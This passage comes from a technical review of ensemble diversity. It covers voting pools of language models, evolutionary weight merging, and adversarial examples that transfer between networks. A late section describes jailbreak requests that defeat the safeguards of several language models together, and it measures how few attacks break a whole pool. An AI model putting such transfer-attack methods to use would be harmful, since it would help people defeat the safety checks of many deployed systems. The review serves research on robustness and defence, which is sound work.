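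| Accuracy held constant | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and average member | −0.398 | −0.515 | −0.175 |
| All three members | −0.284 | −0.204 | −0.065 |

On MMLU-Pro, the relationship holds under both controls. On TruthfulQA, it holds under the first, but whether it holds under the stricter one depends on how the marking program handles unclear or unfinished answers. On MuSiQue, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

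Some of this relationship is pure arithmetic. For three models, the gain over the best member is

1 − B − 3D + 2F

where B is the best member's accuracy, D the average co-failure rate of the three pairs, and F the share of questions on which all three fail. If B is 90%, D is 4% and F is 2%, the vote gains two points. If D rises to 5% and nothing else changes, it loses one. A negative correlation is therefore to be expected, and the audit's contribution is to show how strong it is in real pools. Once Kim knew the accuracy of every member, none of the five measures noticeably improved predictions of the vote's gain on new questions.

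### What survives at equal accuracy

Kim did not test the selection methods of Tieman and Markou or Turkmen and colleagues, but the published results allow a partial check. Even after matching, Tieman and Markou's selected sets were slightly more capable than the comparison sets, so the researchers also corrected for the remaining difference. This correction reduced the selected sets' advantage from 1.95 to 0.84 more right answers per 100 questions, so more than half of the apparent gain came from capability. The reduction in wrong answers shrank much less, from 1.58 to 1.26. The best members were also almost equally good in both groups (84.7% and 84.4%), so this reduction would probably remain under Kim's first control, but nobody has tried the stricter one.

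The set that Turkmen and colleagues selected beat the five most accurate models. Those five have the highest average accuracy by definition, so the selected models must have won by complementing each other better. The improvement over GPT-5-chat was about half a percentage point, which may not be worth the cost of four more models.

Combining different models helps most clearly when they are about equally good. Chen first tested all 455 sets of three from 15 models of mixed quality. On hard questions, voting scored an average of ten points below the best member of the set. When Chen kept only six models of similar accuracy, combining three different models (error correlation 0.42) beat combining three answers from the best model (0.80) by an average of 2.7 points. On mathematics problems, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

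Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, found the same dependence on accuracy in weighted pairs of models. Error correlation alone explained at most 9% of the variation in how much a pair gained, but an accuracy-adjusted version explained 67% on one large set of questions.

Several selection methods from 2026 weigh both accuracy and diversity. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) builds teams one model at a time, scoring candidates on quality, uncorrelated errors and different predictions. It reports better results than selection on quality alone. The right balance depends on the task. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), one model writes a final answer after reading five proposals. Choosing the most accurate proposers worked poorly on competition mathematics, and choosing the most diverse ones worked poorly on MMLU-Pro.

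A developer who has already settled on a main model can choose a partner for it by measuring how often each candidate is right when the main model is wrong. *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026) selected partners this way for labeling spans of text, and the rule worked better than choosing by accuracy or by measures of difference that treat the two models alike. This rule suits a system that consults the partner only when the main model seems unsure. For a majority vote, the developer also has to count the cases in which the partners are wrong and the main model is right.

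The evidence on whether to mix models from different companies is less consistent. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of selecting models for difficult science questions. Choosing within a single family gave the best results relative to using one model, although Turkmen and colleagues did better by mixing families. The two studies used different tasks and ways of combining answers, so a developer would have to test both options. Marjanović and colleagues also found that enlarging the pool often made the system perform worse than its best single model.

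Tieman and Markou suspect that their effect is modest partly because current models are not very diverse. Their 38 models came from 20 providers, yet on open-ended prompts, every pair of models gave answers that were close in meaning. Tieman and Markou attribute this to similar training data, architectures and methods, and possibly to companies training on the outputs of one another's models.

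## Breeding language models by merging

Breeding creates new models, whereas selection from a pool is limited to models that have already been trained. Since 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI has published several methods that combine the weights of existing language models, test the results and use the best ones as parents. The earlier methods aim for one good model, while a 2026 version keeps a group of them, as an N-version system would need.

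### Combining weights instead of training

Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, point out that architecture search takes a lot of computation because it has to train every candidate. The 400 small image networks of Zaidi and colleagues took 267 GPU hours. One of the language models that Akiba and colleagues used, which has seven billion parameters, was trained on a further 100 billion tokens (word fragments) just to learn Japanese. They estimate that such training takes more than 10,000 GPU hours. Training 400 candidates this way would take more than four million GPU hours, even if each started from a finished English model.

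Merging avoids this cost by reusing training that others have paid for. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower task, which changes its weights slightly. The list of these changes, τ, is called a task vector. If several models began as copies of the same base model, a program can add their changes together:

θ_child = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in a version trained on mathematics and 0.48 in a version trained on Japanese. The changes are +0.06 and −0.02. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.5, the child's weight is 0.52. The child is ready to test after the program does the same for billions of weights.

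The sum makes sense only if a given weight does a similar job in every parent. Fine-tuned copies of one base model usually meet this condition, but models trained from different random starting weights generally do not.

Testing is now the main burden. Akiba and colleagues tested 1,000 candidates on 1,069 questions each, which comes to more than a million answers. *Model Merging* (2026) calls this repeated testing the drawback of evolutionary merging. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next, can find good mixing weights with fewer tests.

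### Evolving a merging recipe

Akiba and colleagues merged three models descended from Mistral-7B to make one that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. One parent was trained on Japanese and the other two on mathematics in English. Their program drops a random share of each parent's changes to Mistral-7B's weights and enlarges the rest to compensate. Where the parents change a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. Each parent has two settings, the share of its changes to keep and how heavily to count them, so six numbers describe the whole merge.

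An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES searches for good values of these numbers. It draws a batch of recipes at random around a starting point, builds and tests a model from each one, and moves the centre of the next batch towards the recipes that did best. It also adjusts how widely it searches in each direction.

On 250 new questions, the three parents scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%, and the evolved model scored 52.0%. The same merging method with standard settings reached 35.2%, and fine-tuning a parent on the questions used in the search reached at most 43.2%. The gain over the parents is partly due to the marking, which required both a correct number and reasoning written in Japanese. A parent that could do the mathematics but not write Japanese failed, so combining the two skills was enough for a large gain.

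The researchers also used evolutionary search to stack layers from different models, leaving the weights inside each layer unchanged. The resulting model scored 36.4% with stacking alone and 55.2% when the merged model was one of those stacked. In principle, layer stacking does not require the models to share a common ancestor, although all the models in this experiment did.

### One model for each mix of skills

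Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, combined merging with quality-diversity search. They fine-tuned three copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to specialise in writing code, querying databases and operating a computer through commands. The search then ran as follows:

1. Set up one archive per skill. The coding archive is a 15-by-15 grid in which a model's database and operating-system scores determine its cell, and each cell keeps only the best coder. The other two archives work the same way with the skills exchanged.
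2. Take the archives in turn, and pick two parents from the current one, favouring models that are good at all three skills.
3. Merge the parents with random mixing weights.
4. Mutate the child by strengthening or weakening the main directions in which its weights differ from the base model.
5. Test the child on all three skills and store it in any archive where it fills an empty cell or beats the occupant.
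6. After 1,200 generations, merge the best model from each archive into a single final model.

The mutation in step 4 lets the search reach models that mixing alone cannot. It raised the average score from 49.4% to 51.7%, while ordinary random mutation lowered it to 48.5%. The final model scored higher than the corresponding specialists on coding (76.4% vs. 70.4%) and operating systems (42.6% vs. 30.4%), but lower on databases (38.2% vs. 42.4%).

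Kuroki and colleagues note that the archives hold hundreds of models, which could work together, but they tested only the final merged model.

### Competition and attraction

Somebody has to choose the behaviours that define a grid, and a poor choice preserves useless models. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) presents M2N2, a method that doesn't use a grid. Its models compete by sharing the credit for each question, as Liu and Yao's evolutionary classifiers did, so if z(j) models in the archive answer question j correctly, each receives 1/z(j) of a point.

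The program picks the first parent, A, according to these shared scores. It picks the second using an attraction score, which adds up 1/z(j) over the questions that a candidate, B, gets right and A gets wrong. The score favors candidates that correctly answer questions A misses, especially questions that few other models get right. To merge the parents, the program picks a random position in the list of weights and a random mixing ratio, then uses that ratio before the position and the reverse ratio after it. The child enters the archive if it beats the worst model there. Over many generations, repeated splits allow different parts of the network to come from different parents.

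The main language experiment merged WizardMath-7B, a mathematics specialist, with AgentEvol-7B, which is good at tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. Each method kept an archive or population of 15 to 25 models and ran 1,000 tests, which took about a day on four high-end GPUs. The last row of the table is calculated from the parents' scores.

| Model | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
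|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| AgentEvol | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Merged by CMA-ES | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Merged by M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| Both parents kept, each given its own task | 74.2 | 88.9 | 81.6 |

M2N2 produced the best merged model, but that model lost nearly half of its parent's ability in mathematics. Anyone who can store two models would do better to keep both parents and send each task to the right one, since a program can easily tell a mathematics problem from a shopping task. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, found the same with other specialists. On hard tasks, sending each question to the right specialist scored 0.50, while averaging the specialists' weights scored 0.41.

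The random split contributed about 2.3 points to M2N2's average. Attraction contributed 0.5 points, which is less than the variation between runs, so this experiment gives little evidence on whether pairing complementary parents helps. Attraction had a clearer effect in a test with small networks that recognise digits.

### Keeping the whole group

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to breeding versions for redundancy. Its system, AC/DC, starts with three fine-tuned versions of one base model and breeds models for 50 generations, while another language model keeps writing new problems to test them on. A model scores highly by solving problems that fitter models fail, with extra credit for problems that most of the population fails. At the end, AC/DC chooses the three or eight models that together solve the most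 problems.

Dai and colleagues report coverage, as Machida did for image classifiers, so the uncovered questions are those that all the models got wrong. They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, since a group could otherwise reach full coverage by guessing. The table gives their results as rates of joint failure, averaged over eight test sets. For comparison, they drew eight answers from one parent, and eight from the three unmerged parents.

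| Base model | Eight bred models | Eight answers from the general-purpose parent | Eight answers from the three parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 29.9% | 28.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.0% | 25.6% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 21.2% | 22.7% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 39.6% | 46.7% | 46.4% |

In the three Qwen families, breeding eight models reduced joint failures by at most 1.5 percentage points compared with asking one model eight times. Asking the unmerged parents repeatedly reduced them further, although the Qwen3 result depends on one unusually high programming score for the parents. Without that test set, the bred models do slightly better. Dai and colleagues object that somebody had to choose how many answers to take from each parent, but that choice is much easier than running a search.

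The DeepSeek result is better because the general-purpose parent was poor at mathematics and programming, skills the other parents could supply. Joint failures fell from 65% to 36% on one set of mathematics problems but rose from 44% to 51% on general knowledge. Breeding spread specialist skills through the group, while the group's coverage of other subjects shrank.

A real system also has to choose one answer. Dai and colleagues had judging models select from the eight answers. In all three Qwen families, the bred group scored within one point of a single model run repeatedly, and for DeepSeek it scored about eight points higher.

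Further breeding may not increase variety. *EvoGM* (2026) trains a program to propose mixing weights and makes the best merged models the parents of the next round. Gilestro tested a simpler form of repeated merging on three lines of small language models, each of which learned a new skill every generation. When each line also had to merge with another every generation, accuracy eventually fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Lines that never merged reached 0.80, and lines that could skip a harmful merge reached 0.79. By the last generation, the lines that could skip merges skipped all of them.

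### Different skills and different errors

CycleQD and the M2N2 language experiment preserve or combine skills, such as coding and shopping. An N-version system gives every version the same task, so it needs versions that make different errors within that task. Consider two models, A and B, on a test set of 100 coding questions and 100 database questions:

| Questions | A wrong | B wrong | Both wrong if errors overlap fully | Both wrong if errors never overlap |
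|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 coding | 4 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 100 database | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| All 200 | 24 | 24 | 8 | 0 |

A is better at coding and B is better with databases, whether or not their coding errors overlap. If the errors overlap fully, B gets every coding question wrong that A gets wrong, so using B to check A's code gains nothing. If the errors never overlap, B could expose all of A's mistakes. CycleQD uses only the total scores, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

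Its grid can even break up the more useful pair. Two models with almost the same three scores belong in the same cell, and the grid keeps only the better one, even if the two never fail on the same question.

M2N2 and AC/DC use results on individual questions, so they could in principle reward different errors on one task. However, none of Sakana AI's four papers reports the co-failure rate or error correlation for pairs of offspring. Akiba and colleagues chart which questions each model got right, but do not calculate how often two merged models failed together. Abrantes and colleagues track coverage of the training questions and how evenly each question divides the archive into right and wrong models. The second measure is highest when half the models are wrong, which is bad for a majority vote.

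Coverage is a poor substitute because it only measures whether at least one model is right, not how many are wrong. Abrantes and colleagues calculate that 20 classifiers guessing digits at random would cover 87.8% of pictures.

### Errors inherited from a common ancestor

Starting from the same pre-trained weights makes models easier to merge, but it may also make them fail together. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compared pairs of image networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights with pairs trained from random weights. Averaging the weights of a pre-trained pair gave a network that worked about as well as its parents, while averaging a randomly started pair gave a much worse one. The pre-trained pairs also had fewer pictures on which only one network was wrong, and their mistakes looked very similar.

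These networks learned from the same pictures after pre-training, whereas the parents of a merged language model usually learn from different texts, so the parents' errors may differ more. But closely related language models can also make nearly identical errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Llama model that accepts pictures and a text-only relative gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. This case is extreme because the picture model was built on the related language model. On average, a shared architecture has only a modest effect.

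Siblings can differ from each other even less than their parents can. In the Japanese mathematics experiment, two children could differ only in six numbers and the random choice of which changes to drop, which together determined all seven billion of a child's weights. If the base model learned a false fact and no parent's fine-tuning corrected it, every child is likely to repeat it. Mutation and random splits widen the range of possible children, but Dai and colleagues report that merged models typically inherit their parents' limitations along with their strengths.

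Merging can also correct errors. Akiba and colleagues found that merged models solved some problems that all three parents had failed. Some of these problems probably needed both Japanese and mathematics, so no parent had all the skills they required. The gain therefore doesn't show that merging removes a false belief that all the parents share.

Merges tend to fail when the parents are less alike, which limits the obvious remedy of breeding from more varied parents. When Kuroki and colleagues merged six pairs of image-segmentation models, the similarity of the parents correlated with the quality of the result at 0.83. When AC/DC started with Llama 3, it did worse than repeated answers from a single model, which Dai and colleagues attribute to incompatible parents. Gilestro disagrees about the cause. In Gilestro's experiments, long separate training did no harm by itself, and merges failed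 when the parents had learned conflicting ways to answer the same questions. Across 39 pairs of language specialists, the merge lost more accuracy the more often the parents disagreed, with a rank correlation of 0.45. On either account, a breeder has to avoid some of the differences that a redundant system might use.

Gilestro also merged small image classifiers trained from different random starts, after renumbering their internal units to match. If that worked for large language models, parents would no longer need a common ancestor.

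### A fitness function for voting

Models with shared ancestors are likely to make similar errors, but a search through thousands of children can keep those that are right where the others are wrong. AC/DC provides some evidence that this helps. In a test with Qwen2, a group of eight models selected for fitness alone had a coverage of 67.8%. Adding the reward for solving tasks that fitter models fail raised it to 69.0%. With three models, the gain was 2.5 points.

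These rewards suit a system that can recognise the one right answer in a group. A majority vote needs a different reward. Suppose a program is looking for a third model to join two others, and the candidate answers a question correctly. The value of that answer depends on the other two:

| Other two models | Credit under M2N2 | Added to coverage | Added to majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
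| Both wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One right | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both right | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

M2N2 gives the most credit when only the candidate is right, but the other two can outvote it. The vote depends on the candidate only when exactly one of the others is right. For fixed partners, the fitness function should therefore be

F = share of questions on which the candidate is right and exactly one partner is right

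A less accurate model can be the better third member of a vote. Suppose the partners are both right on 850 of 1,000 questions, split on 120 and both wrong on 30. One candidate is right on 920 questions, including 72 of the split ones, so the vote makes 30 + 48 = 78 errors. Another candidate is right on only 900 questions but gets 90 of the split ones right, so the vote makes 30 + 30 = 60 errors.

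A program that used F alone would accept a candidate that fails all 850 easy questions, because its two partners would outvote it on them. The group would then depend on both partners continuing to work. The program should therefore also require a minimum accuracy, and replace each of the three members in turn so that none remains weak. If the system can stop safely when its versions disagree, F should also penalise a candidate for giving the same wrong answer as a partner, because comparing their answers cannot reveal that error. All the questions must come from the task that the system will perform, and the final group must be tested on new ones, because a search through thousands of candidates will favour some that were merely lucky.

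This fitness function doesn't require the three members to be related. A developer could breed one member from Qwen models, one from Llama models and one from Mistral models. Merging would happen only within each family, but every child would be scored against the current members from the other two. Each merge would then have compatible parents, and no two members of the final group would share weights. They could still share errors, as existing models from different families do, and the experiment would test whether selection can reduce that overlap.

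## Attacks that carry over from one model to another

The error rates reported so far come from inputs that nobody designed to make a model fail. An attacker can search for inputs on which several versions fail together, however rare they are in normal use. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the attacker can pick the input with the highest difficulty, θ, so a low average difficulty over ordinary inputs offers no protection.

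### Small changes that cause errors

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For pictures, the usual limit is that no pixel value may change by more than ε on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers often use ε = 0.03, about 8 of the 255 steps in which a computer stores brightness, and people often cannot see a change that small. An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate its gradient, which shows how the loss responds to each pixel. The attacker then repeatedly changes the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss, staying within ε.

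A direct attack uses the target's weights. A transferred attack uses other networks that the attacker has, in the hope that the altered picture will also fool the target. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how well transferred attacks work on an ordinary ensemble of three small networks trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks were made without access to those networks, using separate ensembles trained on the same pictures. The target was right on 93.9% of unaltered pictures, 9.6% with ε = 0.01 and none with ε = 0.03. The test was strict, because a picture counted as right only if the target correctly classified all 30 altered copies of it.

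### Fragile features

Yang and colleagues adopt an explanation that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 for why attacks carry over. Picture collections contain robust features, such as the outline of an animal, which survive small changes to the pixels. They also contain fragile features, faint patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can erase or replace. Training for accuracy rewards a network for using either kind. Networks trained separately on the same pictures tend to learn similar fragile features, so a change that misleads one network often misleads the others.

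Fragile features are useful on ordinary pictures, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal that several networks depend on the same ones. The standard remedy, adversarial training, is to train each network on attacks against itself. This makes the network rely on robust features but lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

### Giving each member different weaknesses

DVERGE lets the members of an ensemble keep fragile features but trains them to use different ones. Suppose x is a picture of a dog and xₛ a picture of a cat. For member j, the program looks for a picture that stays close to the cat but produces almost the same values as the dog in one layer of the network:

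x′ⱼ = the picture z that minimises ‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x)‖², with no pixel of z more than ε from xₛ

Here fⱼ(z) is the list of values that the layer computes for z. The result looks like a cat to a person, but member j is likely to label it a dog. Every other member i then learns to label it a cat, by minimising

the sum over all j ≠ i of Lᵢ(x′ⱼ, "cat")

where Lᵢ is member i's loss. Yang and colleagues first considered maximising member i's loss for the label "dog", but that loss has no upper limit, so training might never settle.

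The full procedure is as follows:

1. Train all the members normally.
2. Before each pass through the training pictures, pick a layer at random.
3. For each batch of pictures, draw a second batch at random and use the two to make misleading pictures from every member.
4. Update each member once on the misleading pictures made from all the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, making new misleading pictures each time because the members have changed.

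Training three networks took 10.5 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary training and 11.5 for adversarial training.

Yang and colleagues compared DVERGE with two earlier methods. ADP, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), trains members to spread their remaining probability differently over the wrong labels. GAL, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019), trains members to have dissimilar gradients. With ε = 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one DVERGE member also fooled another. The figure was 60% to 70% for ADP and over 80% for one pair of GAL members.

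These are the percentages of CIFAR-10 pictures that ensembles of three classified correctly:

| Training method | Unaltered | Transferred, ε = 0.03 | Direct, ε = 0.01 | Direct, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| ADP | 92.8 | 0 | 9.3 | 0 |
| GAL | 88.3 | 39.8 | 9.3 | 0 |
| DVERGE | 91.3 | 51.0 | 37.4 | 2.2 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 48.2 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 81.4 | 75.3 | 71.4 | 44.1 |

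DVERGE helps a lot against transferred attacks and loses little accuracy on unaltered pictures. With eight members, its score on transferred attacks rises to 65.0% when the attacks are made from ordinary ensembles. When Yang and colleagues made the attacks from other ensembles trained with DVERGE, the scores fell to 23.8% for three members and 32.0% for eight. An attacker who knows the training method but not the weights therefore does much better.

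DVERGE by itself barely works against direct attacks with ε = 0.03, even though only 3% to 6% of attacks transfer between members. That transfer rate comes from attacks designed to fool one member, while a direct attack on the ensemble is designed to fool several members with the same change.

### Two linear classifiers

A simple example shows how both results can be true. Suppose each picture has just two features, u and v. Classifier A is right when u is above 0, and classifier B is right when v is above 0. For a picture with u = v = 1, an attacker can fool A by lowering u by slightly more than 1. The gradients of A and B are at right angles, and because B ignores u, this attack does not transfer.

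An attacker who knows about both classifiers lowers u and v together. If the limit is on the largest change to any one feature, as ε is for pixels, fooling both classifiers takes no larger change than fooling A alone. If the change is measured as a straight-line distance, fooling both takes 1.41 instead of 1. Different gradients stop the attack on A from transferring, but they provide little or no protection against a joint attack.

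A and B are linear, so their gradients are the same everywhere. A neural network's gradient changes from one input to the next. Replace B with a curved classifier, C, whose score is

v − k(1 − u)²

and which is right when the score is above 0. At u = v = 1, the gradients of A and C are also at right angles. But once the attack on A has lowered u to 0, C's score is 1 − k. With k = 0.5, C is still right. With k = 2, C is wrong as well, even though the attacker never considered it. Comparing gradients at the original picture reveals nothing about this, because k determines how quickly C's gradient turns as the picture changes.

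### The smoothness condition

*TRS* (2021), short for Transferability Reduced Smooth, contains a theorem about this effect. For an attack that tries to make two models give the same chosen wrong label, the probability that both are right on the original and fooled by the altered version is at most

(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / [ℓ − εG(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²]

ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on unaltered inputs, and ℓ is the smallest loss that either model has for the attacker's label on any of those inputs. G is the largest possible size of the gradients, and ε is now a straight-line distance. S is the highest cosine similarity between the two gradients at any input, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. β is the fastest rate at which either gradient can change, so a linear model has β = 0 and a smooth one has a small β. The bound applies only when the denominator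 is positive.

Suppose ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.2, ℓ = 4 and εG = 1:

| Gradients | βε² | Upper limit on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction (S = 1) | 0 | 10% |
| Right angles (S = 0) | 0 | 8.7% |
| Right angles (S = 0) | 1.5 | 25% |
| Right angles (S = 0) | 2.3 or more | no guarantee |

In this example, making the gradients different improves the guarantee only slightly, and a lack of smoothness can remove it. The square root in the formula equals the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. It appears because an attack can follow the direction halfway between them, as the joint attack on A and B did.

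TRS training therefore adds two penalties. One is for similar gradients, and the other is for the largest gradient found anywhere near each training picture. The similarity penalty uses the absolute value of the cosine, because exactly opposite gradients would make two models contradict each other. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures that each ensemble classified correctly under direct attacks:

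| Training method | One step, ε = 0.02 | Fifty steps, ε = 0.01 | Fifty steps, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for similar gradients only | 56.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DVERGE | 63.8 | 37.1 | 10.5 |
| TRS | 44.2 | 50.5 | 15.1 |

The gradient penalty alone is useless against a fifty-step attack, as the theorem suggests. It looks better than TRS against a single-step attack, so a developer who compared the two methods using only that weak attack would choose the wrong method.

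### Attacks designed for the whole ensemble

Several earlier defences had looked strong only because their developers tested them with weak attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed an attack for each of thirteen published defences. These attacks greatly reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, including three ensembles tested on CIFAR-10.

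One of the ensembles used ADP, whose developers had reported 48% accuracy with ε = 0.01 against attacks of only ten steps. More and larger steps lowered this to 10%, and repeated attempts lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified picture and moves towards the original, lowered it to 0%.

In another ensemble, each network answered a different yes-or-no question about the label, and the combined answers formed a code that could tolerate some errors. Its accuracy under attack dropped from a reported 57% to under 5%. Standard attacks had received useless gradients because the ensemble's final calculations were numerically unstable. This problem, called gradient masking, makes a system look robust because the attack fails to find errors that exist.

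The third defence, EMPIR, was the closest to an N-version system. It took a majority vote of three networks that stored their numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and attacked the average. Under this attack, the majority vote classified 1.5% of pictures correctly.

Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combining several weak defences does not make a strong one. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) concludes that an ensemble of linear classifiers is only as strong as its weakest weighted majority. In a vote of three equal members, that majority is the pair that is easiest to fool together. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argues that no ensemble can withstand direct attacks unless its members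 can. *CARE* (2024) found that, in security applications, attacks adapted to a simple ensemble defence defeat it easily.

A more recent defence combined predictions from several layers of one network, which received each picture at several resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11% in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Their first evaluation had a bug that allowed changes to the pictures ten times too large, so tests can also make defences look too weak.

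### What survived

Zhang and colleagues write that adversarial training is the only approach without a mathematical guarantee that has held up. Two other approaches come with guarantees. Certification calculates a provable lower limit on a model's robustness. Randomised smoothing combines a model's answers to as many as a thousand noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds with high probability. This is a kind of vote, but it uses only one model, so it does not need different models to have different weaknesses.

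Diversity can still improve adversarial training in some respects. Yang and colleagues found that adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 77.2% to 81.4%. The combination also did better against transferred attacks and small direct attacks, but it did worse than adversarial training alone against direct attacks with ε = 0.03. The choice of diversity method may not matter much in such combinations. *Two is Better than One* (2025) compared ADP, GAL, DVERGE and a fourth objective within one newer defence, and the accuracies differed by at most 2.3 percentage points.

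The results for DVERGE and TRS come from the teams that developed the methods. Yang and colleagues found that running their attacks for up to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. That check would not reveal a weakness to a different kind of attack, and a different kind of attack finally reduced ADP's accuracy to zero. Nobody appears to have published an independent attack designed for either DVERGE or TRS.

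### Transfer between architectures

Using different architectures makes transfer harder but does not prevent it. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) found that different architectures reduced transfer substantially, while different random starting weights had no effect. *NAT* (2025) tested attacks on 41 models. With ten tries, attacks built on a convolutional network fooled transformers 44.9% of the time and hybrids of the two 74.1% of the time. With forty tries, the rate for transformers rose to 53.5%.

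Transfer also depends on the direction. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), attacks made on a convolutional network were much less effective against a transformer than attacks in the opposite direction. A developer who tests only attacks made on the convolutional network will overestimate how well the pair resists attack. Combining several transformers may be a particularly poor choice. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) measured transfer rates of 91% to 93% between transformers and 72% to 82% between convolutional networks.

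*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks made on adversarially trained networks transfer to other models better than attacks made on ordinary networks, including between convolutional networks and transformers. This would be expected if robust networks rely on features that most other networks also use. Publishing the weights of a robust network could therefore help people attack other systems.

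Some attacks make natural-looking changes to a picture instead of adding faint noise. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) looked for such changes that fool one model. The resulting pictures also fooled convolutional networks, transformers, state-space models (a newer design) and models trained to resist attacks.

### Shared weaknesses in language models

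Requests that get past the safeguards of one language model often get past those of others, even when the models differ in architecture, size and training data. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) explores whether small models could therefore screen requests for larger ones.

In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest number of attacks that can defeat a given share of a pool of models, where one successful attack is enough to defeat a model. A low number means the models share weaknesses. The exact minimum is too hard to compute, so the researchers repeatedly look for an attack that works on as many of the models not yet defeated as possible. This method can overestimate the minimum.

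They first tried this on classifiers of handwritten digits. A pool with varied architectures took more attacks to fool than pools with a single architecture, although its networks were also more accurate (99.2% on average, compared with 98.0% and 98.3%). They then trained twenty of the varied networks further on labels from one teacher network. After this, fewer attacks were enough to fool 85% of the pool, even though the individual networks were about as easy to fool as before.

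Language models trained on the outputs of a shared teacher showed a similar pattern. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to make every model in a pool produce a harmful answer.

| Pool | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them Qwen | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

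Further training can also weaken a model's own safeguards, which would lower these numbers even if the models did not become more alike. In a third pool, of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% while the number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of the pool fell by 15%, so weaker individual safeguards probably explain only part of the decline. Since companies sometimes train on one another's outputs, models from different companies may share more weaknesses than one would expect.

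The number of attacks needed to defeat every model does not directly measure how safe a vote among them is. Suppose one attack defeats five of eight models, and each of the other three needs its own attack. The count is four, which looks fairly diverse, but the first attack alone defeats the majority. The builder of a voting system needs to know whether any single input can defeat a majority of the models.

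### Searching for architectures that resist transfer

Architecture search can reduce the transfer of attacks between models. In *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability*, Operiano, Pora and colleagues (2021) evolved networks to resist attacks made on a fixed reference network, ResNet-34. Their program keeps a population of four or five architectures and makes two children of each in every generation, with four or five mutations per child. It trains the children with a penalty for gradients similar to the reference network's. A child's fitness is the lower of its accuracy on unaltered pictures and its accuracy on attacks transferred from ResNet-34, so it must do well on both to score highly. A child replaces the architecture in the population most similar to it if the child is the fitter of the two.

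After 50 generations on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Network | Unaltered pictures | Attacks made on ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ordinary training | 78.4% | 23.1% |
| ResNet-34 architecture, trained with the gradient penalty | 80.8% | 42.9% |
| Best evolved architecture, trained with the gradient penalty | 81.1% | 54.1% |

The penalty accounts for about 20 points of the improvement and the new architecture for another 11. The evolved network also scored 54% to 55% on attacks made on four other standard networks, so its resistance was not specific to attacks made on ResNet-34. In a second experiment with a fifth as many training images, evolution barely helped against transferred attacks (63.2%, versus 63.1% for the reference architecture with the penalty).

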